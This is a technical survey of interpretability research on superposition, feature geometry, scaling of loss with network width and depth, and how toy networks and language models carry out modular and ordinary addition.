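Features of real text are correlated. A passage that mentions December, for example, is more likely than most to mention Christmas. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) kept the autoencoder but replaced its artificial data with data from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The features are the collection's 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and contains a 1 for every one of these words that appears there and a 0 for every one that does not.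 There are about 1.6 million training inputs. Their correlations come from real writing, but the researchers still know every feature.

In a network with 200 dimensions, the word directions clustered by meaning, with groups such as verbs, proper names and sports. In one with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months lay in calendar order around a circle when the researchers plotted them along their two main axes of variation. Neither pattern resembled a set of polytopes. Other researchers had already found both patterns in language models. A second collection of web text also produced clusters, along with a circle for the days of the week.

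Prieto and colleagues attribute these patterns to constructive interference, which is easiest to see without the ReLU. The best network of this kind keeps the data's top m principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. If the data vary in only m directions, and each feature is measured from its average, the network rebuilds every feature exactly and the interference on feature i equals (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)xᵢ. When ‖Wᵢ‖² is 0.2, for example, the feature's own signal supplies a fifth of the correct value and correlated features supply the rest. Real text varies in m directions only approximately, so the ReLU and a negative bias still have to suppress false positives.

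The word "Christmas" illustrates both effects. On its own, it produces an output of only about 0.2 instead of the correct 1. Words such as "December" push the output up, and interference from other words improved the result in 81% of the test passages that contained "Christmas". When all twelve months appear together, their contributions almost cancel, so the network does not wrongly detect "Christmas". The network barely represents "Beatles" in isolation, but in real passages it accounts for more than half of the variance in whether that word appears.

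The geometry also depends on width. In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues created 12 artificial features that behave like months, with neighbours often active together. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the network arranged them in a circle. With 6 to 10, it formed antipodal pairs like those in the original toy model. With 12, every feature's direction was at right angles to the others. Six is the fewest dimensions in which 12 features can form antipodal pairs without interference between the pairs.

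Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in language model training, favours constructive interference. To filter out interference with a ReLU, a network must give each represented feature a direction of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. If the network relies on the data's principal components instead, the squared lengths add up to only the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, the totals would be about 10,000 and 800. In the experiments on Wikipedia text, the clusters weakened as the width rose from 200 to 800, and adding weight decay brought them back.

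A single network can use both methods. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words at an R² threshold of 0.5, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU. Even words that the network reconstructed poorly, with an R² below 0.3, fell into sensible clusters. A feature's position among related features is therefore weak evidence that the network represents that feature accurately.

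### An error in the assumptions

Toy models predict polytopes where language models have clusters because they assume that features occur independently. Engineers would call this a model-form error. The small size of the original networks does not explain it, since a network with only 12 correlated features and two dimensions forms a circle. Guo and colleagues used 10,000 independent features, as many as there are words in the Wikipedia experiment, and their trained networks closely followed a theory that treats interference as random noise. Changing the width or sparsity of such a network could not have placed "December" near "Christmas", because no two features in its data are more closely related than any other two.

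Elhage and colleagues knew that the assumption of independent features was doubtful and ran small experiments on correlated ones. Training placed correlated features at right angles when there was room, side by side when there was less, and merged them into one direction when there was less still. But these features came in separate pairs or sets. According to Prieto and colleagues, such data lack the broad shared patterns found in text, such as the cycle of the seasons, which a network can capture in a few dimensions while keeping the features distinct.

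Replacing the independence assumption is not enough to predict a language model's feature geometry. As the Wikipedia networks widened, the directions for the months approached right angles to each other, while those for the Roman numerals stayed in an ordered pattern. Predicting the geometry of a particular group of features would therefore require knowing how many features share the available dimensions, and nobody knows that number for a language model.

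Prieto and colleagues also knew about the clusters and circles in language models before they designed their experiment, so the match explains an existing observation and is not an independent test. They did move one step up the validation hierarchy by training a small transformer on the Wikipedia text, and found the same clusters and month circle. However, the transformer's task was to report which of 16,000 words had appeared so far. Like the autoencoder's task, this rewards recording which words are present, and it is quite different from predicting the next word.

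A circle can also form because the model's task requires it. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so there were no correlations to exploit. Yet the network's city vectors contained a map, from which a linear readout predicted the coordinates of cities left out when the readout was fitted, with an R² of 0.98. The network had learned the coordinates because it needed them to work out directions. A month circle in a language model might likewise come from calculations with dates, from the way months occur together in text, or from both. To find out, one could train the model on text in which the months occur together differently and see whether the circle changes.

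### Spurious connections between features

Interference affects circuits as well as individual features. If two neighbouring layers both hold features in superposition, the overlaps create connections between unrelated features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study these connections by treating the toy autoencoder as a very simple circuit that should copy each feature to itself. Without compression, the matrix connecting inputs to outputs would have ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With compression, this matrix is WᵀW, which has many non-zero entries off the diagonal. They call these entries interference weights.

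Two toy networks, trained from different random seeds, each represented 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. The real connections were positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. *Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier Anthropic study, had found a similar pattern in the connections from features to output tokens in one-layer language models. The resemblance suggests that language models have interference weights too.

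But the researchers chose the toy's settings partly to produce this resemblance, which is the calibration problem again. They stopped training early because the toy then looked more like the language model. Some real and accidental connections in the language model were also similar in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate the two kinds. To reproduce this, the researchers had to build a second toy model and search for suitable settings, and the pattern disappeared with full training. Olah and colleagues describe the work as very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in all of it.

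Correlated features also make it harder to say which connections are accidental. Researchers can define interference by comparing each connection with the one an uncompressed network would have, or by removing the connection and measuring the effect on the loss. The link from "December" to "Christmas" in the Wikipedia autoencoder is interference under the first definition, because an uncompressed network would just copy "Christmas". It is probably real under the second, because it improves the output. Two networks trained on the same text would probably both have the link, since it comes from the text and not from the random seed. Researchers who removed all interference under the first definition could therefore remove connections that the network uses. Testing each connection separately is impractical in a large model, because ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections.

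### Evidence from large language models

Prieto and colleagues define superposition by two conditions: the features' directions overlap, and a single decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. To show that a layer with m dimensions represents more than m features, researchers would have to recover more than m features in this way. Much of the evidence usually cited for large models does not meet this standard.

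A neuron can respond to several unrelated features even without superposition. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features lie along two neurons. If the whole arrangement turns by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, although the feature directions are still at right angles. Judging what a neuron responds to from the inputs that activate it most is also unreliable. According to the survey, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at such inputs for random directions and found coherent patterns about as often as they did for trained neurons.

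The success of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is also indirect evidence. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an Anthropic study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, credits the toy models with prompting researchers to apply dictionary learning, a family of methods that includes SAEs. These methods have since extracted millions of interpretable directions from language models, far more than the models have dimensions. But researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary before training it, so the number of directions it returns does not show how many features the network has. It is also unclear whether those directions are the network's own features. *Case Study*, an online assessment of the superposition hypothesis, says the success of SAEs is consistent with superposition in real models but does not confirm it.

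Experiments on adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to cause errors, come closer to testing superposition as a cause. In the original toy model, vulnerability to these inputs more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe later experiments by Stevinson and colleagues on artificial classification tasks. Once the network had as many dimensions as classes, the class directions no longer overlapped and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In image-recognition transformers, narrowing the network strengthened the correlation between the pattern of successful attacks and the overlap between classes. These results support superposition as a cause of vulnerability in networks with too few dimensions to keep features separate, but the experiments did not involve language models.

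Researchers have measured overlapping directions, and their effects on behaviour, in large language models. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) studied versions of Meta's Llama with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. They built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, each by averaging the differences in activations between ten pairs of opposites. The cosine similarity of two axes, a measure of their alignment, closely tracked the correlation between the corresponding ratings in a survey of 1,750 Americans. If the axes had been at right angles, any three dimensions would have accounted for about 9% of their variation. In the larger model, the top three accounted for more than 33%.

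Kozlowski and Boutyline then shifted the models' activations for a word such as "piano" along the beautiful–ugly axis and tested whether the model associated the word more with "soft" or "hard". The answers moved in proportion to the cosine similarity between the beautiful–ugly and soft–hard axes, which shows that overlap between directions changes what a large model outputs. These side effects were smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so was the intended effect.

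The larger Llama model's vectors have 8,192 dimensions, far more than 32 axes need to be at right angles, so the overlap between the axes does not show that the model is short of dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, which occurs because the concepts are related, and the overlap in Llama looks structural. Part of it may also come from how the researchers built the axes. If beautiful–ugly and soft–hard both contain some of a more general good–bad feature, the axes overlap even if the underlying features do not. The results are therefore better evidence that related concepts have related directions, as in the Wikipedia autoencoder, than that features outnumber dimensions.

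Features outnumber dimensions most clearly at a language model's output. The last matrix has a direction for every token in the vocabulary, and there are usually many more tokens than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. If tokens count as features, this is superposition. Shi and colleagues note that the language-model measurements behind a proposed law relating loss to width also treat tokens as features. They add that these measurements cover this matrix but not the intermediate layers.

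A count of features in the intermediate layers can be too low or too high. A linear probe can miss features that need a non-linear readout, as in the case of two features in one dimension. Probes can also find features that the network never uses. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Hänni and colleagues that a linear readout of suitable random one-layer networks can tell whether any given pair of inputs is active together, even though nobody trained the networks to compute this. A convincing demonstration that a layer with 8,192 dimensions represents more features than dimensions would need more than 8,192 separately defined features, accurate recovery of all of them, and interventions to confirm that the model uses them.

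## Loss and network width: a toy prediction checked in language models up to 70 billion parameters

A wider network has more room for its features, so the error from interference between them should fall as width grows. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a toy model to predict how fast this error falls and compared the prediction with language models of up to 72 billion parameters.

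The toy model was meant to explain neural scaling laws, the smooth curves along which a language model's loss falls as the model grows. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Part of the loss is roughly proportional to 1/N^a, where N is the number of parameters and a is a constant called the exponent. Developers use these curves to plan training runs, but researchers disagree about what causes them.

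### Two regimes in the toy model

Liu and colleagues used the toy autoencoder from the superposition experiments, but made some features more common than others. On average, one feature was active in each input. Their largest experiments had 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions.

They controlled superposition with weight decay, which let them change the amount of superposition without changing the data. They tried both the usual positive values and negative ones, which push the length of each direction towards 1. With positive decay, the network represented about as many features as it had dimensions and left out most of the others, which they call weak superposition. With negative decay, it represented every feature, which they call strong superposition.

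Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the ignored features and depends on how common they are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the total frequency of the ignored features, and therefore the loss, falls with width m as 1/m^(α−1). When α is 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. If the frequencies fall exponentially instead, the loss does not follow a power law.

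Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. Because the loss is a squared error, it depends on how small the squares of the overlaps Wᵢ·Wⱼ can be. For ν directions of length 1 in m dimensions, a bound that Welch proved in 1974 says that the largest overlap is at least

κ = √[(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))]

For 50,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least κ, which is about 0.015, so at least one pair must be 0.86° or more away from a right angle. When directions greatly outnumber dimensions, κ is close to 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions; here that is 0.0156. A related result in the survey by Shi and colleagues implies that the average squared overlap can't be lower than κ², or roughly 1/m. If a network gets close to this limit, doubling its width halves the squared overlaps and the loss.

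The trained toy networks followed this rule, with a fitted exponent of 1.01 ± 0.05 when feature frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly. The rule fails if a few features are much more common than the rest. Once α exceeds about 1.5, the exponent rises to roughly 2(α − 1), a pattern that Liu and colleagues observed and partly explained but did not derive.

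### The check on language models

To compare the toy with language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and the model's output matrix as W. No token's direction had a length near zero, which suggests strong superposition, and token frequencies followed a power law with α near 1, well below 1.5. Under these conditions, the toy predicts that loss falls as 1/m. Liu and colleagues identified the regime from these measurements rather than from the loss, so this step avoids the calibration problem. However, published scaling laws already implied an exponent near 1, so the toy did not predict an unknown result.

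The toy model's loss is a squared error, whereas a language model's loss is logarithmic. Liu and colleagues considered a language model whose final vector points exactly in the direction of the correct token's vector. They expanded the logarithm for small overlaps and found that the main term depending on width is again a sum of squared overlaps. The argument requires the lengths of the token vectors to change little as width grows, which they confirmed. It also assumes that the sum of the unsquared overlaps depends on the text, not the width.

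They then measured four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. The average squared overlap in the output matrix roughly followed 1/m, but the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. They also measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

L = C/m^a + L₀

The fit uses the same C and a for every model, but a separate L₀ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The best fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. A second estimate comes from Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling. Their size-dependent loss falls as 1/N^0.35 and N grows as m^2.52, so a is 0.35 × 2.52, or 0.88 ± 0.06.

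Both estimates are about two error margins below 1. A tenfold increase in width would cut this part of the loss by a factor of 10 with an exponent of 1, about 8.1 with 0.91, and about 7.6 with 0.88. The difference grows with larger increases in width. A hundredfold increase would cut it by a factor of 100 with an exponent of 1, but by about 66 with 0.91. Extra width does not reduce L₀, which includes the unavoidable uncertainty about what a writer will say next.

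The same kind of toy model predicted the wrong arrangement of individual features when it assumed they were independent, and this version also assumes independence. An average over all pairs of tokens is less sensitive to such errors, because closely related pairs, such as "December" and "Christmas", are a small fraction of the roughly 1.25 billion pairs among 50,000 tokens.

### Separating width from depth

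Developers usually make larger models both wider and deeper, so the fitted exponent includes any effect of the extra layers. If depth grew in exact proportion to width, a loss that depended only on depth, and was proportional to 1/ℓ for ℓ layers, would produce the same curve. The toy model has no transformer layers, so it can't be used to predict their share of the loss. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that in well-proportioned models, the layers and limited width should contribute similar amounts of loss.

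Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted separate terms for width, depth and the amount of training data to 203 Chinchilla results. The exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. This fit is better evidence for the width law than the original one because it allows for depth. They excluded the 40 results with the highest loss, mostly from early in training, which did not follow the same curves. When they fitted the formula to a random 80% of the results, it predicted the rest, which came from models in the same size range, with an average error of 0.40%.

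In *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), Liu and Gore propose that the width and depth exponents are both exactly 1 in current language models, whatever the training data. Since the number of parameters N is roughly 12m²ℓ for width m and depth ℓ, the best shape for a given N then has a fixed ratio of width to depth, about 64 for Chinchilla. At that shape, width accounts for twice as much of the loss as depth, and their combined contribution falls as 1/N^(1/3), close to the measured exponent of 0.35. But Liu and Gore set the width and depth exponents in advance in their main fits, so a good fit shows that the data are compatible with an exponent of 1, not that they favour it over 0.9. They also describe the Pythia evidence for width and depth, which comes from fitting a formula with three adjustable numbers to six models, as less conclusive than their evidence on training time.

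Most of this support comes from one group at MIT. Outside that group, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers in 152 shapes, with 300,000 to 50 million parameters, and looked for the best shape at each size (*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*). If the best ratio of width to depth were fixed, a tenfold increase in parameters would multiply both by about 2.2. In their fit, it multiplied the best depth by about 2.9 and the best width by about 1.9. This is only weak evidence against a fixed ratio, because Liu and Gore expect their law to hold for large models and these were tiny. Chinchilla's developers, whose models were much larger, increased depth more slowly than width.

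### One exponent, several possible causes

In the study of depth, the same exponent had two different causes, so an exponent alone is weak evidence of its cause. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained toy networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer teacher network. When the teacher's layers all differed, the loss fell in inverse proportion to the number of layers (an exponent of 1), apparently because each layer made a rough attempt at the whole task and their errors partly cancelled. When the teacher's layers were identical, the smaller network could approximate a smooth process in steps. The exponent was then about 3 after full training, but about 1 when training was incomplete.

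To decide between them, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues compared the changes made by neighbouring layers in language models. These changes pointed in largely unrelated directions, as they did in the first toy model but not in a smooth process. This favours error cancellation, although the researchers say they cannot rule out other mechanisms. A later paper, *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026), notes that they did not explain why the layers behave so similarly.

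The width exponent has several possible causes too. If a network's parameters all perform the same task with independent random errors, averaging those errors also makes the loss fall as 1/m. Liu, Liu and Gore reply that this theory mainly applies to networks with more capacity than their task needs, whereas language models have too few dimensions for their features.

Other theories attribute scaling laws to the data. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) develops one that treats width and depth separately. In theories of this type, the network learns common patterns before rare ones, so the exponent depends on how quickly pattern frequencies fall, as it does under weak superposition. The weak-superposition formula gives an exponent of 1 when α is 2. Token frequencies have an α near 1, which counts against this explanation if tokens are the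 relevant features. The explanation remains possible if the relevant features are concepts in the model's intermediate layers, whose frequencies are unknown.

The overlaps in the output matrix are weak evidence about what causes loss to scale with width. As Guo and colleagues note, randomly chosen directions also have average squared overlaps of about 1/m. An untrained language model with a random output matrix would therefore pass the overlap test, even though its loss would be equally bad at every width. In Oliver and colleagues' terms, the test is not sensitive enough to what the prediction depends on. It does rule out a matrix in which most tokens share a few directions. Shi and colleagues also conclude that the measurements do not identify what causes loss to scale throughout the network.

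### Changing the width directly

A stronger test would change the width and keep everything else the same. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) describes language models trained on the same text with 12 layers and widths of 576, 768 and 1,152. Adding layers to the middle model reduced its loss more per added parameter than widening it did. Three widths are too few to test the law, because a formula with three adjustable numbers can fit any three steadily falling losses that level off.

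In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) trained "student" models of five widths, from 128 to 1,024 dimensions, to imitate Pythia-410M. Every student had 24 layers, like the teacher. The gap between student and teacher fell as width increased, with an exponent of 0.47, so a tenfold increase in width would cut the width-dependent part of the gap only to about a third. Sarkar and Deka attribute the gap to features that narrow students drop entirely, not to interference among the features they keep.

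This result may still be compatible with the toy model. Guo and colleagues found that loss falls as 1/m only above the critical width at which a network represents every feature. Sarkar and Deka estimated that width at 1,065, so all five students were below it. The estimate might have been higher with a larger SAE dictionary, since they based it on 28,665 active features from a dictionary of 32,768. Pythia-410M, at 1,024 wide, is below the estimate too, yet Liu, Liu and Gore included it and smaller Pythia models in a fit that gave an exponent near 1. The students also had much less training than ordinary language models, which may have distorted the exponent.

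Liu, Liu and Gore changed the amount of superposition in the toy model while keeping its width fixed, but none of these experiments did the same in a language model. The researchers point to nGPT, a design that keeps vectors at length 1 and trains faster, as a possible example of such a change. nGPT is weak evidence because it changes the hidden states as well as the weight matrices.

Researchers could also change the data by training models of several widths on artificial text in which token frequencies fall with α = 1.8. The exponent should be 0.8 if the loss comes from ignored tokens, and stay at 1 if it comes from averaging random errors. The toy's rule for strong superposition gives 1.6, but toy networks with enough room for all their features fell short of it, so the true prediction may be closer to 1. An exponent clearly above 1 would favour superposition over both alternatives. Until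 someone runs such a test, the agreement supports using the formula for models like those measured, but is only weak evidence that superposition causes the loss to fall.

### Beyond 70 billion parameters

Liu, Liu and Gore expect the width law to matter less in larger models. They observe that developers mostly added depth when scaling from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters, and predict that the loss from the transformer layers will become important at that scale. Extending the fitted curve would miss this change.

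Frontier models have also grown in a way that neither width nor depth captures. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 has about 23 times as many parameters as the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but its width is an eighth smaller, so the width law alone would predict a slightly higher loss for it than for Llama. Many of DeepSeek-V4's parameters are in "experts", alternative MLPs of which the model uses only a few for each token. Liu and Gore expect this change to leave the exponents the same but to shift the multipliers, especially the one for depth.

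The law also covers only loss on ordinary text, before post-training. Liu, Liu and Gore caution that models with the same loss but different amounts of superposition may differ in how well they reason or how well they respond to reinforcement learning.

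## Modular addition: from a one-layer network to arithmetic in language models

The width law describes a single curve, but interpretability researchers have also asked whether a complete algorithm carries over from a toy network to a large one. The best-known case is modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. After one group worked out how a one-layer transformer does this, several others looked for the same method in language models with billions of parameters.

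### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The network had a width of 128, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got almost all the others right too.

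The network represents each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. These angles add up to 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°. The hour at 90° is 3, so 10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12.

The network stores each angle as a point on a circle, given by its cosine and sine, so it can't simply add the angles. It uses two identities from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

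sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 300° and 150°, these give 0 and 1, the coordinates of the point at 90°. The network gives every possible answer a score, or logit, equal to the cosine of the angle between that answer and the computed point. On the clock, the answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, and a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network avoids near-ties by using several circles. Each circle places the number n at the angle 2πkn/113, where k is a whole number, called the frequency, that differs between circles. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. An answer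 that is off by eight still scores 0.998 on the circle with frequency 14, but only about 1.4 across all five.

A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the logits, the loss rose substantially, and when they removed everything else, it fell by 70%. They found broadly similar results with other depths, moduli and amounts of training data. But they caution that this network solves one task with one circuit, that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more circuits, and larger ones.

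### A second algorithm for the same task

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks, trained on addition modulo 59, can learn a different algorithm. They named the rotation method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

The Pizza starts with the same circle but averages the two points. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 5 lies in the direction of 225°, as does the midpoint between 9 and 6. The midpoint between 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, at 45°. All three pairs sum to 3 modulo 12, and the midpoints of all such pairs fall on one line through the centre. The network therefore only has to find which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite slices it falls in. This requires only absolute values, which ReLUs compute easily, whereas the Clock has to multiply the two inputs together.

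The Pizza has a weakness when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although the sums are 2 and 0. Numbers that are nearly opposite give a midpoint near the centre and a weak signal. In the formula for the logits, this appears as an extra factor:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

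Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and w is the angle between consecutive numbers. Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the logits depended on the difference between a and b. In a network whose attention they fixed at a constant value, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits for each circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. That network answered 33% of the problems correctly with only one circle left and 91% with three.

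"The Clock and the Pizza" varied the strength of attention from constant attention to fully learned attention. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with strong attention mostly learned the Clock algorithm. In wider networks, the switch came at a higher attention strength, so widening a network can change its algorithm even if the task and data stay the same.

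The Clock did not transfer reliably even between toy networks, and many of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained used neither the Clock nor the Pizza. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail. Most networks in this sample had weakened attention, so these shares don't apply directly to ordinary transformers. All the networks in the comparison of Clock and Pizza answered every validation problem correctly, so accuracy alone could not have revealed which algorithm a network used.

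### Circles in language models

Language models also represent numbers periodically. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the vectors that models look up for the numbers 0 to 999 and measured how strongly they repeat at each interval. They found peaks at intervals of 2, 5 and 10 in models ranging from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The same peaks appeared in language models that are not transformers, in older methods for turning words into vectors, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text.

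A peak is weak evidence that a model has usable information about remainders. Fu and colleagues trained several designs with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its vector. A transformer scored 85 (0 is chance and 100 is perfect). An LSTM, an older type of network, scored at chance, although its peak at period 10 was larger. This can happen because the average vectors for numbers ending in 3 and in 4 can differ even when individual vectors vary so much that the two groups overlap. Fu and colleagues proved that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for such a probe to work. But in trained language models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect.

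*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines whether GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B use periodic representations when they add. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. The paper describes each number's vector as a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. This takes nine quantities, one for the line and two (a cosine and a sine) for each circle.

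To test the description, they gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's vector with the helix's approximation of the original number's vector, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, about 86% of the 8.34 rise from inserting the actual vector. A general-purpose compression to the same number of dimensions recovered 73% of that rise. The helix did worse than this compression on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the models' number vectors probably contain other structure too.

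The several periods serve the same purpose as the toy model's five frequencies. On a circle of period 100, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. These add up to 342°, the position of 95, but 94 and 96 are only 3.6° away. On a circle of period 10, neighbouring numbers are 36° apart and the sum is at the position of 5, which rules out 94 and 96.

### A clock or a collection of rules

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. The model kept roughly 75% of its performance when formulas based on the helix replaced the real inputs to these neurons.

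However, they could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. They suspect that the models use the trigonometric identities. The Clock and the Pizza both begin with circles and differ in this step, so the evidence supports rotation in a broad sense more than the specific algorithm of the toy network. They also found that the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama than in the other two models, and they acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

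Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion by studying GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8B and 70B Llama 3 models. They tested all four basic operations, mainly in the 8B Llama, with prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which attention heads and MLPs mattered, they replaced the activations of each with those from other prompts. When they then set the activations of all the other components to their averages, the remaining circuit kept 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer. Within the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

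Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One responded when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of answers in that range. Others responded when an operand was even, or when the result left a certain remainder after division by a given number. An automated procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", in which each rule slightly raises the logit of the right answer and together the rules make that answer the most likely.

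They tested this by switching off all the neurons for one type of rule. Accuracy on the prompts covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. The remaining accuracy fits their account, because each prompt falls under several rules. They acknowledge that people defined the types of rule and may have imposed human categories on the model. Models that read numbers one digit at a time might also work differently.

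Pythia-6.9B also seemed to develop differently during training than the toy network. Nanda and colleagues found that their network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the rotation circuit, and only later discarded what it had memorised. In Pythia-6.9B, the rules developed gradually and accounted for most of the arithmetic at every checkpoint examined. But the earliest checkpoint examined was at step 23,000, when the model could already do arithmetic, so it may have gone through a period of memorisation before then.

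In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a more interpretable approximation of the model to trace how it adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One path combines features for "near 36" and "near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other combines features for last digits of 6 and 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

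The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in text without explicit sums. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count up from 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which is good evidence that the model uses the last-digit path in more than one context. Lindsey and colleagues do not report what share of Claude's addition the two paths explain. Across all tasks, their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that even these successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

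### Six months after August

None of these studies tested modular addition, the toy network's task, because they used ordinary addition, which does not wrap around. Questions about months do wrap around, and language models represent the months in a circle. A model could therefore answer "what month is six months after August?" by rotating halfway around a circle of twelve, just as the toy network would. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B does this, using questions about months, weekdays and hours. When the step was no longer than one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions.

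The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than using the circle of twelve for the addition. Feucht and colleagues showed this by finding a small set of directions in the model's activations that carried the result and copying the values along them from one prompt to another. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Across the three kinds of question, this copying produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time, and for months it worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

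Copying in the opposite direction is more informative because it can distinguish an ordinary sum from a sum modulo 12, which would be the same for 9 and 21 (both September). Copying from questions with these two sums made the model output different numbers. Copying produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never made a month more likely. When the model gave the wrong answer to a question such as "twenty months after October", copying still revealed the correct sum, 30, in 63% of cases. Many of the model's mistakes therefore happened when it converted the sum to a month.

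The sum appears at layer 18, and a circle for the resulting month appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25. At layer 18, the researchers instead found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. They located these circles using ordinary addition problems, then changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours by moving its activations around them. They had to multiply the circles' radius by ten to do this, which suggests that other parts of the model also influence the answer.

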